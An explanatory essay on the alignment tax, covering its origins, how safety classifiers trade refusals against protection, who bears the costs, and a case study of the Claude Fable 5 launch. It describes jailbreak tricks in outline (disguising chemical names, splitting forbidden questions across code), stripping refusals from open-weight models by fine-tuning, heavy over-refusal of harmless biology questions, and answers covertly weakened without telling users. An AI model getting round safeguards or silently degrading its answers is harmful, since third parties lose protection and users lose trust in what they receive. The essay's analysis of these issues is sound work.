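# Who bears the alignment tax and who can avoid paying it

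## What the alignment tax is and who can end up paying it

The alignment tax is the extra resources spent and performance lost in making an AI system safe and aligned, compared with building an equivalent system without that effort. Roughly, an aligned system tries to do what the people responsible for it want and does not help anyone cause serious harm. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum about AI risk, includes developer time, computing power and lost performance in the tax, which it also calls the "safety tax". It describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all its usefulness, so the only choice is between an unsafe system and none. Real systems probably fall in between.

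### Where the term comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, described the alignment tax before it had that name, in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), published on the explanatory website Arbital. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Yudkowsky argued that a safe AGI needs extra code and testing, and that its builders cannot always take the fastest route. He compared two imagined projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one careful and one taking every shortcut. He proposed that the careful project will normally take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He based that figure mostly on analogies to space probes that nobody can repair after launch, secure operating systems and hospital equipment, not on measurements of AI projects.

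The computer scientist Paul Christiano named the alignment tax in an August 2019 talk at the EA Global conference in San Francisco, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry lists the talk as the first known use and notes that Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". In this phrasing, whoever insists on alignment also bears the tax, but in the AI industry these are often different people.

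Christiano saw two ways to respond to the tax, paying it and reducing it. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, paying it means persuading individual companies or governments to accept the tax, or helping groups of them coordinate so that they all accept it. Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's post about the talk, *AI alignment landscape* (2019), placed this work under strategy and policy. Researchers can reduce the tax, so that paying it takes less resolve, by advancing the kinds of AI that are easiest to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

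Many researchers now work on the second response. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, attributes part of the tax to training models to imitate complete model-written answers, which disturbs their general reasoning along with their behaviour on dangerous requests. The paper proposes letting the model write its own answers and concentrating the corrections on the few words that determine whether it helps.

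Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* restates Christiano's pair as finding techniques that provide more safety per unit of cost or enlarging the developer's safety budget. Redwood adds that this budget model fits a developer that chooses the measures that reduce the most risk for the money, but fits less well when the pressure comes from regulators or a public with different ideas of what counts as safe.

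### How developers train a model, make it refuse and serve it

A developer, the organisation that trains a model, starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it is a poor assistant and has not been trained to refuse requests. The next stage is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations with good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Some of these examples show the model declining a dangerous request. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the usual outcome as a model that answers questions and writes code on request but refuses what its developer's safety policy forbids, such as instructions for violence.

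In *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on 550 billion tokens of text. The safety examples came at the end, in post-training, where they made up 150,000 of the 2.15 million conversations (7 percent) and 26,000 of the 270,000 preference pairs (about 10 percent).

The same team also tried starting earlier, by adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up roughly 1 percent of the training text. Before any post-training, the model picked the misaligned action on 9 percent of test questions, down from 45 percent, while average scores on seven capability tests dropped by at most 4 percentage points. This is Christiano's second response in practice, though the models were small and the safety test used two-option questions about imagined scenarios.

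Once a model is finished, its developer decides how to offer it. A closed model is available only through services that the developer controls or authorises. People send requests over the internet and never hold the model itself. Because every request passes through such a service, the developer can add safeguards around the model:

- a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous
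- monitoring of how customers use the service
- bans on the accounts of people who misuse it

A classifier sometimes blocks a harmless request, which is called a false positive. Some services use a fallback, sending the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers layering safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

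An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. A downloaded copy keeps its refusal training but is not covered by the developer's monitoring or account bans, and whoever runs it decides whether to put a classifier in front of it. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can also remove the refusal behaviour. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy report on open-weight AI, warns that nobody can contain such models after release and that others can fine-tune them to get round the built-in safeguards. Misuse is also harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026.

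### Leike's three kinds of cost

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided alignment taxes into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes in his late-2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. If the unaligned model scores Z on some task and the aligned one scores less, the difference is the tax on that task. Much technical research uses "alignment tax" for this alone. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, defines it as

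$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the pretrained model and θ_safe is the same model after safety training.

Leike preferred to express the loss as extra computing power. If the aligned model matches the old score only by writing two answers to each question and keeping the better one, it needs twice the computing power per question, a tax of 100 percent. In Leike's other example, the model writes four answers on a tenth of all tasks, which Leike counts as a 40 percent tax. By the same method it should be 30 percent, since the model would have written one of the four answers anyway. The conversion is still useful because it expresses a drop in test scores as an amount of computing power, which has a price.

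Development taxes are the researchers' time, computing power, and pay for people who rate answers that go into alignment itself. Time-to-deployment taxes are the months between having a pretrained model and having one safe enough to release, during which customers who would have paid for the unaligned version cannot buy it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a related distinction, using "alignment burden" for the resources a given method needs to bring a model up to a safety target and reserving "alignment tax" for the capability lost once the model meets that target.

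These categories describe what form the tax takes, but not who bears it. For example, OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Leike classes this as a performance tax, and it fell directly on users with harmless requests. OpenAI may have borne some of it too, since the rival generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and spread more widely. Leike warns that this is only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways.

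### Four possible payers

According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), the costs of making AI systems follow the law could fall on developers, deployers and users. Deployers include client firms, meaning businesses that build their own products on a developer's model. The costs could also fall on society, including third parties, meaning people who neither make nor use a model but whom it can harm. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) cites work by Gabriel and Keeling that treats alignment as an arrangement among the AI system, its user, its developer and society.

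A developer pays when it hires people to compare thousands of answers and holds back a finished model until they are done.

A client firm might sell hospitals a tool for checking drug doses, built on a closed model. If the model's developer adds a classifier that wrongly flags some questions about overdoses as attempts at poisoning and blocks them, the firm has to engineer a way round the blocks or explain them to its customers, although it had no say in the classifier.

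Users bear the alignment tax when they get worse answers, and some bear more of it than others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, found that safety training generally worsened answers more for people writing in other languages than for people writing in English. The loss appeared on harmless questions that sound sensitive, and came partly from refusals and partly from less detailed or less practical answers.

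Third parties can lose money when a model has no working safeguards. For example, a fraudster might use the model to write a convincing scam that takes a pensioner's savings. Her loss is not, strictly speaking, part of the alignment tax, but someone else's spending on safety might have prevented it. It should still be counted, because otherwise leaving out a safeguard looks like a pure saving.

### Three ways of not paying

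To say that a developer "avoids" the alignment tax can mean quite different things.

The developer may have passed the cost on to its customers, either by raising prices or by leaving them to put up with the safeguard's false positives. The share of a cost that a seller shifts to its buyers is called the pass-through. The safeguard stays in place, so third parties are as well protected as before.

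Someone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model by downloading it and fine-tuning it until it stops refusing requests. The result is known as an uncensored model. Removing the safeguards doesn't recover the money and time the developer spent on them, but it can recover the performance tax, which benefits whoever runs the altered copy.

Or the developer may never have added the safeguard. That avoids all three of Leike's alignment taxes and puts pressure on more careful rivals, because their customers can leave. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market.

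A single decision can combine these. A developer that pays for refusal training and then publishes the weights gives up the monitoring and account bans of a closed service, and also gives strangers the means to undo the training.

### Where the word "tax" misleads

No authority collects the alignment tax the way a government collects an ordinary tax. Developers largely choose how much to spend on alignment, and a developer that spends nothing has not necessarily broken any law.

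The word "tax" also implies a loss, but some safety work improves the product. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with human feedback to follow instructions. Leike reports that people on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the plain GPT-3 model, which was more than a hundred times larger. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on the same forum as the LessWrong entry, builds on results like this and points out that all the major AI companies adopted training from human feedback, probably because they could not compete without it rather than out of concern about catastrophe. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* expresses a similar hope that lawful systems will bring an "alignment subsidy" if they turn out to perform better and carry less legal risk.

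One reader of the negative-tax essay objected that human feedback teaches a model both to be helpful and to refuse, and that the model would probably be more capable still if raters rewarded helpfulness alone. The reply was that refusals are a small part of what this training changes. That is true, but the objection seems right about what to compare. Nearly any assistant looks like an improvement over a raw pretrained model, but refusals are still a disadvantage when the alternative is an equally polished assistant that nobody taught to refuse. Leike conceded something close to this, noting that the InstructGPT comparison left out content restrictions, which might carry a tax of their own.

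The size of the tax is a poor guide to how much protection the safeguards provide. The *Second Key Update* reported in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Yoon and colleagues found that many of the non-English cases they tested fell into a "double-penalty zone," where safety training protects less and reduces usefulness more than it does in English. One of their four models, Qwen3-32B, seemed to have a low tax in several languages, but only because its safeguards were failing to engage there.

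## What developers pay in computing power, staff and delay

Before releasing a model, a developer has to staff and carry out safety training and testing, and it earns nothing from a finished model while this work delays the release. After release, a classifier that checks every request uses computing power for as long as people use the model. The most precise published figures are for classifiers.

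### Computing power for training and for lost performance

Safety training probably takes little computing power. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, 150,000 of the post-training conversations were about safety. Even at a thousand tokens each, they would total 150 million tokens, less than 0.03 percent of the 550 billion in the pretraining text. The models were small, though, and a large developer's methods may use much more computing power.

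Costs after release recur with every request, and Leike's conversion of lost performance into computing power puts them on a common scale. Suppose that on a fraction p of tasks the aligned model has to write n answers, and keep the best, to match the unaligned one. On all other tasks one answer is enough. The added computing power is then

$$\text{tax} = p \times (n - 1)$$

The formula subtracts 1 from n because the unaligned model would have written one answer anyway. For Leike's two examples, it gives 1 × (2 − 1), or 100 percent, and 0.1 × (4 − 1), or 30 percent.

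Some losses can't be converted into computing power. If a classifier blocks a harmless question, generating more answers doesn't help, so researchers who measure classifiers report refusals separately from computing power.

### What a classifier adds to every request

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put two classifiers around a Claude model. One reads the request, and the other reads the answer token by token as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. To train the classifiers, the team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.

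The first prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a commercial product. For the next version, the team lengthened the permitted list, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. This version covered only chemical weapons. It raised the share of blocked jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) from 14 to 95 percent, but added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

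The refusal figure is uncertain because 0.38 percent of the 5,000 sampled conversations is only 19. The increase was also more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 percent.

The 23.7 percent is a share of what it costs to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-priced model. Claude Opus 4 sold for about five times as much. If it also cost about five times as much to run, the same classifiers would add a little under 5 percent to its running costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the classifiers the company has run against bioweapons since mid-2025 account for close to 5 percent of total inference costs (the costs of running a finished model)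 for some models.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then sharply reduced the computing power required. The older design judged the request and the answer separately, and attackers exploited this by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. Their first step, an "exchange classifier" that reads both together, was harder to fool but used 50 percent more computing power than the older pair.

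The team reduced that extra computation in two steps. They first added a lighter classifier that reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the better classifier. The lighter one can raise many false alarms, because a flagged exchange gets a second check rather than a refusal. They then replaced the lighter classifier with a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while it writes. In the paper's worked example, which uses Google's Gemma models, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

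| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system uses roughly 1 percent extra computing power on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and that refusals dropped 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The 0.38 percent figure comes from the 2025 paper, which tested different classifiers on different traffic. Compared with the team's own version of the older design, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, so the saving in computing power is much more impressive than the reduction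 in refusals. The final system also refused slightly more than the two-stage version without the probe.

OpenAI has reported a far higher number. Its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, reasons about whether content breaks a written safety policy, which takes longer than running an ordinary classifier. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), this reasoning took as much as 16 percent of total computing power in some recent launches. That is about 19 percent on Leike's scale, which measures the extra computing power as a percentage of the rest. The 16 percent figure is the top of a range, and OpenAI often starts a new model with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts both as it learns what the risks are.

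The two companies' figures cover different safeguards. Anthropic's 1 percent is for protection against a narrow class of weapons questions, while OpenAI's tool also checks images, video and conversations about self-harm. The 1 percent figure therefore can't be applied to safeguards in general.

### Spending heavily only on dangerous tasks

A developer can spend more on safety for its model's riskiest actions than for the rest, which eases the usual worry that a rival without an expensive safety measure will undercut whoever adopts it. Suppose that one action in a thousand could cause a catastrophe, and that the developer spends a hundred times the normal computing power on those actions, perhaps by having several heavily vetted models check each step. The system as a whole then uses 0.001 × (100 − 1) = 9.9 percent more computing power.

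Leike made a similar calculation for AI systems that carry out alignment research. If the research would cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model, a 1,000 percent tax would raise its cost to only 11 percent of the model's. These systems also don't compete for customers, so a large performance tax on them does less commercial damage.

The arithmetic holds only if p is the share of actions that the developer *treats* as dangerous, which is likely to be larger than the share that really are. Anthropic's classifiers give an idea of how much larger. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05 percent, so the second stage checked about 110 exchanges for every one the system refused. This was practical because the second stage used a small model. If each of those exchanges had instead taken a hundred times the compute of a normal one, total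 compute would have risen by 0.055 × 99, or about 545 percent. Applying the hundredfold treatment only to the 0.05 percent that failed the final check would add about 5 percent.

The screening itself uses computing power. In the two-stage system without the probe, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second but used roughly 77 percent of the total computing power because it read everything.

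A screen can also miss things, which then get no extra protection. Testers working against Anthropic's older classifiers split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. Cunningham and colleagues found that such tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one such attack and 49 percent under another. The gap between those two scores worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find tricks that harm the answers less.

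For some tasks, a developer can restrict access instead of trying to recognise danger. A company does this when it gives a few trusted people access to its bank account and makes everyone else ask them, so it doesn't have to guess which employee is about to make a disastrous transfer. A developer could similarly let only its expensive, vetted AI agents touch the systems where a mistake would be catastrophic, such as the code that trains its next model. A concentrated tax looks most affordable there. It is harder to apply to a chat service, where dangerous questions and recipe requests arrive through the same text box.

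### Staff and outside testing

Leike roughly guessed in late 2022 that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3, counting code, human raters, computing power and researchers' time. The figure is now mainly of historical interest. It covers everything the model learned from human feedback, including how to follow ordinary instructions, so the share spent on safety was smaller.

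More recent evidence on staffing comes from the second classifier paper, which has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, including Leike. Its list of contributions shows that 15 of them worked on infrastructure or monitoring, so getting a classifier to run reliably on live traffic seems to take at least as many people as inventing it. The paper's author list doesn't show how much time each person spent on the work, so it can't be used to calculate payroll.

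Outside testing looks cheap by comparison. For the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues ran a bug bounty through the security company HackerOne, paying outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons, for up to $15,000 per successful report. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers did expose an engineering mistake that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

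Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. The rate was that low because the company paid mostly for results, and many hours of attacking produced none. The testers therefore did part of the work unpaid. Taxpayers probably paid for some of the testing too, since government AI institutes in Britain and the United States also attacked versions of the later system.

Testing continues after launch. When Anthropic put classifiers into regular service, it also set up wider monitoring and a bug bounty to catch the jailbreaks that get past them and improve the defences.

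### Sales lost while a model waits

The steps of alignment training largely have to happen in order. A team collects prompts and example answers, trains a model on them, collects comparisons between the model's answers, trains it again and then has people evaluate the result. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, Leike recalled, and about three by late 2022, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect the process to stay this fast, because developers will need new methods once models do work that people struggle to judge, and those methods will take time to build.

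Releasing every new model a month later would have cut Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 by about $2 billion, as an upper estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for its public share sale, puts that quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than the quarter before. The estimate assumes that all the growth came from new models, so that a month's delay would have moved the whole revenue curve back by a month. The loss is smaller than a full month's revenue because the older models would have gone on selling.

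The true cost is surely lower, and the idle computing power could do other work in the meantime. But even a tenth of that sum is about two thousand times what Anthropic paid its testers in bounties. A developer that wants to spend less on safety would therefore gain more by testing for fewer weeks than by paying testers less. When a developer withholds a model from general release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, the loss has no fixed end.

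Shareholders may add to the pressure. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### What developers get back

Some of this spending pays for itself. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size, according to Leike. People also preferred a small version of InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The computing power needed to generate each token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a customer who was happy with the small model could save money on every request. On Leike's scale, that is a large negative tax.

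The same can hold for a company whose customers need reliability above all. If it sells a research assistant to scientists, for example, work that stops the model from inventing findings also improves the product.

Safeguards can also prevent expensive incidents. Morningstar says a failure could hurt Anthropic's investors through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. The benefit of avoiding these harms is real but hard to budget for, because nobody can identify which lawsuits a classifier prevented.

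Classifiers also let Anthropic release some models that its own safety policy would otherwise have kept off the market. Amodei explains that the policy required stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 and several later models because tests suggested they might help people make bioweapons. Withholding a model would have cost far more than the extra 5 percent or so that Anthropic paid for classifiers. A developer without such a policy does not have to choose between the two.

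Amodei acknowledges that bioweapons classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins, and worries that other companies could lower their costs by dropping theirs. A customer who wants help with a spreadsheet gets nothing extra from such a classifier. It mainly benefits third parties, who don't pay Anthropic for it. Safety work pays for itself most reliably when customers notice the improvement, and they hardly notice protection against rare catastrophes.

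### Why fixed costs weigh more on small developers

A developer pays for much of this once per model or method: designing the safety training, writing a classifier's constitution, building the monitoring system and delaying the release. The more requests a developer handles, the less these costs add to each one. If a safety team costs $3 million a year, it adds 0.03 cents to each request for a developer that handles 10 billion requests a year, and 30 cents for one that handles 10 million.

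Leike thought that a model a tenth the size of GPT-3 would have taken a similar amount of effort to align. If it also cost a tenth as much to develop, that effort would equal 50 to 200 percent of its development cost. Leike noted, however, that in practice developers put larger teams on larger models.

A classifier's running cost is permanent, but it grows with traffic, so a developer with few users pays less. The cost is a larger share of the total for developers serving cheap models, as the difference between Sonnet and Opus showed. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 11 percent. If running its models took half of its revenue, a classifier costing 5 percent of that would take 2.5 percent of revenue, which is a lot for a company with that margin.

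Small developers can reuse some of the fixed work that larger ones have done. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of its Safety Reasoner approach, as two open-weight models that anyone can use for free. A developer writes its own policy in plain language and needs no training examples. OpenRouter, which sells access to hosted models, lists the smaller model at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. If each check reads 2,000 tokens, including the policy, and writes 300, a million checks cost about $240.

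Almost any business can afford that, but the developer still has to write a good policy, test it and deal with false positives. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better on complex risks, and collecting those examples is another fixed cost.

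## What users pay in refusals and weaker answers

When a classifier flags a harmless question by mistake, the developer loses almost no computing power. The false positive mostly harms the user, who gets no answer or an answer from a weaker model. How often this happens depends largely on where the developer sets the classifier's threshold.

### How a threshold trades one error for another

A classifier scores each request on how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a threshold. A nurse and a poisoner might both ask what dose of a heart drug would kill an adult. If they use the same words, their requests get the same score, so the classifier has to block both or neither. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

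When dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless ones. The numbers below are for an invented case in which 1,000 of 10 million requests are dangerous.

| Setting | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.05% | 100 | about 5,000 | 85% |
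| Middle | 99% | 0.5% | 10 | about 50,000 | 98% |
| Strict | 99.9% | 5% | 1 | about 500,000 | 99.8% |

At the middle setting, the classifier correctly identifies at least 99 percent of dangerous requests and at least 99 percent of harmless ones, yet 98 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. The tradeoff also worsens as the setting gets stricter. Going from loose to middle stops 90 more dangerous requests and blocks 500 more harmless ones for each of them. Going from middle to strict stops only 9 more dangerous requests and blocks 50,000 more harmless ones for each.

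In general, if b is the share of requests that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

$$\text{harmless share of blocked requests} = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + d\,b}$$

Whether 50,000 harmless blocks are too many depends on what one dangerous answer could do. Suppose a request has probability p of being dangerous, answering a dangerous request does harm H, and blocking a harmless one costs its user c. Blocking is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)c, which is the same as

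$$p > \frac{c}{c + H}$$

If helping an attacker would be a million times as bad as frustrating a user, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. The developer will then know in advance that nearly every request it blocks is harmless.

Anthropic calls this band of knowingly blocked, probably harmless requests a "safety margin". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks push a request only slightly past the classifier's boundary, so the attacker gains little if the requests just past it are harmless.

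A fallback makes c smaller, so the formula justifies blocking more. But the developer chooses the threshold, while c falls mostly on users and H mostly on third parties. The developer will block too little if it cares too little about third parties, and too much if it cares too little about its users.

To block fewer harmless requests and also let through fewer harmful ones, a classifier has to get better at telling them apart. Refusals that a model learns in training involve the same trade-off. Anthropic reported that on cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

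### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a wider safety margin than any of its earlier models. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic released only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

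Anthropic no longer trusted its earlier, narrow bioweapons classifiers because the new model could help with real laboratory problems. In one test, the model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, an ability useful for gene therapy and potentially for designing dangerous viruses. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later described this as launching "with almost all biology queries blocked".

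Anthropic said that holding the model back until the safeguards were more precise would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". It had already moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. A delay would have cost it far more, given the upper estimate of $2 billion for putting off every new model by a month. Because Anthropic launched without waiting, users were refused answers to harmless biology questions.

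How much those people lost depends on the comparison. Compared with having no Fable 5 at all until August, a biologist lost little, because Opus 4.8 was available either way, and a programmer gained two months of a better model. Compared with having Fable 5 with precise safeguards, the biologist bore a large performance tax. Anthropic's argument relies on the first comparison, which is fair as long as the wide margin is temporary.

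### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers, without notifying users, when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic disclosed this restriction in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its testing and safeguards, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers began objecting within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way.

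The small share of traffic affected is a poor measure of the harm to users. A researcher who gets a visible refusal can try another tool, but one whose answer was weakened without notice may spend a week on bad advice. Anyone who knows this happens also has a reason to doubt every disappointing answer.

Anthropic apologised the day after launch and made the limits visible. It then revised the system card to describe an ordinary fallback to an Opus model. In its apology, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company explained that it had hidden the limits so that it could target them narrowly, with very few false positives. People can work around a visible safeguard more easily, so Anthropic has to make it broader. Users could now see the limits, but some of them also got more refusals.

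### The suspension and the stricter classifier

On June 12, three days after launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from accessing either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

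The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, programmers got more false positives and very little added protection. They did regain access to the model, which every user had lost for nineteen days because of one reported gap in the safeguards. That loss of access gives a developer a strong reason to set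 an even wider safety margin next time.

### The August update and what remains blocked

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked outside and internal experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the update announced on August 7 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. By then Fable 5 had run with the original classifier for about forty days, not counting the suspension.

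The benefit went mainly to clinicians and to people asking about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Anthropic still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5, and acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It plans to serve those researchers through verified-access programmes.

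Later models kept the same arrangement. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but said the safeguards triggered more often than with Opus 5. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many flagged cybersecurity and biology questions still go to weaker models. The wide margin was temporary for everyday health questions but has lasted much longer for specialists.

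A block can also cost users money. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges for some requests it blocks before the model has written anything, including those flagged by the biology classifier. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and only in the categories where it has the fewest false positives. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a wrongly blocked request with 20,000 tokens of documents would cost 20 cents, plus the cost of the fallback model's answer.

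The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so words the user didn't type can trigger them. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back.

### Do the reported fallback rates agree?

At launch, Anthropic said fallbacks occurred in under 5 percent of sessions on average. Outside testers reported much higher rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects several of these rates from before the suspension. For *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) ran eight medical and biological tests before the August update.

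| Source of the figure | What it covers | Refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, an independent tester | Tasks in its general index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI, an independent tester | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| Okonkwo and colleagues | MedQA, medical licensing questions | 17.4% |
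| Okonkwo and colleagues | RareBench, diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% |

These figures can all be true, because Anthropic averaged over all users, including the many who never mention biology, while the tests contain far more science than ordinary traffic does. Anthropic's average is probably accurate, but a biologist can learn almost nothing from it about how often their own sessions will trigger a fallback. If 4 percent of sessions were about biology, and all of those but no others triggered a fallback, the average would be 4 percent and the rate for biology sessions would be 100 percent.

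The company's phrase "almost all biology queries" fits the Vals AI result but overstates the problem for clinical medicine, since Fable 5 answered more than four fifths of the MedQA questions. The preclinical, basic-science part of the exam accounted for 92 percent of the questions it refused, compared with 45 percent of those it answered.

The testers' figures also indicate how much worse a fallback answer is. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56 percent when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. So about 40 percent of the correct answers came from Opus 4.8, and users of the combined system lost very little.

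The loss in accuracy is larger on harder questions. On MedXpertQA, which uses specialist board-exam questions, Okonkwo and colleagues found that Fable 5 was right on 66.1 percent of the questions it answered. Opus 4.8 was right on 52.7 percent of the full set. The gap of about 13 points is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost when a fallback model answers, because the questions Fable 5 refused may have been harder or easier than the rest. On MedQA, the same comparison gives a gap of less than 2 points.

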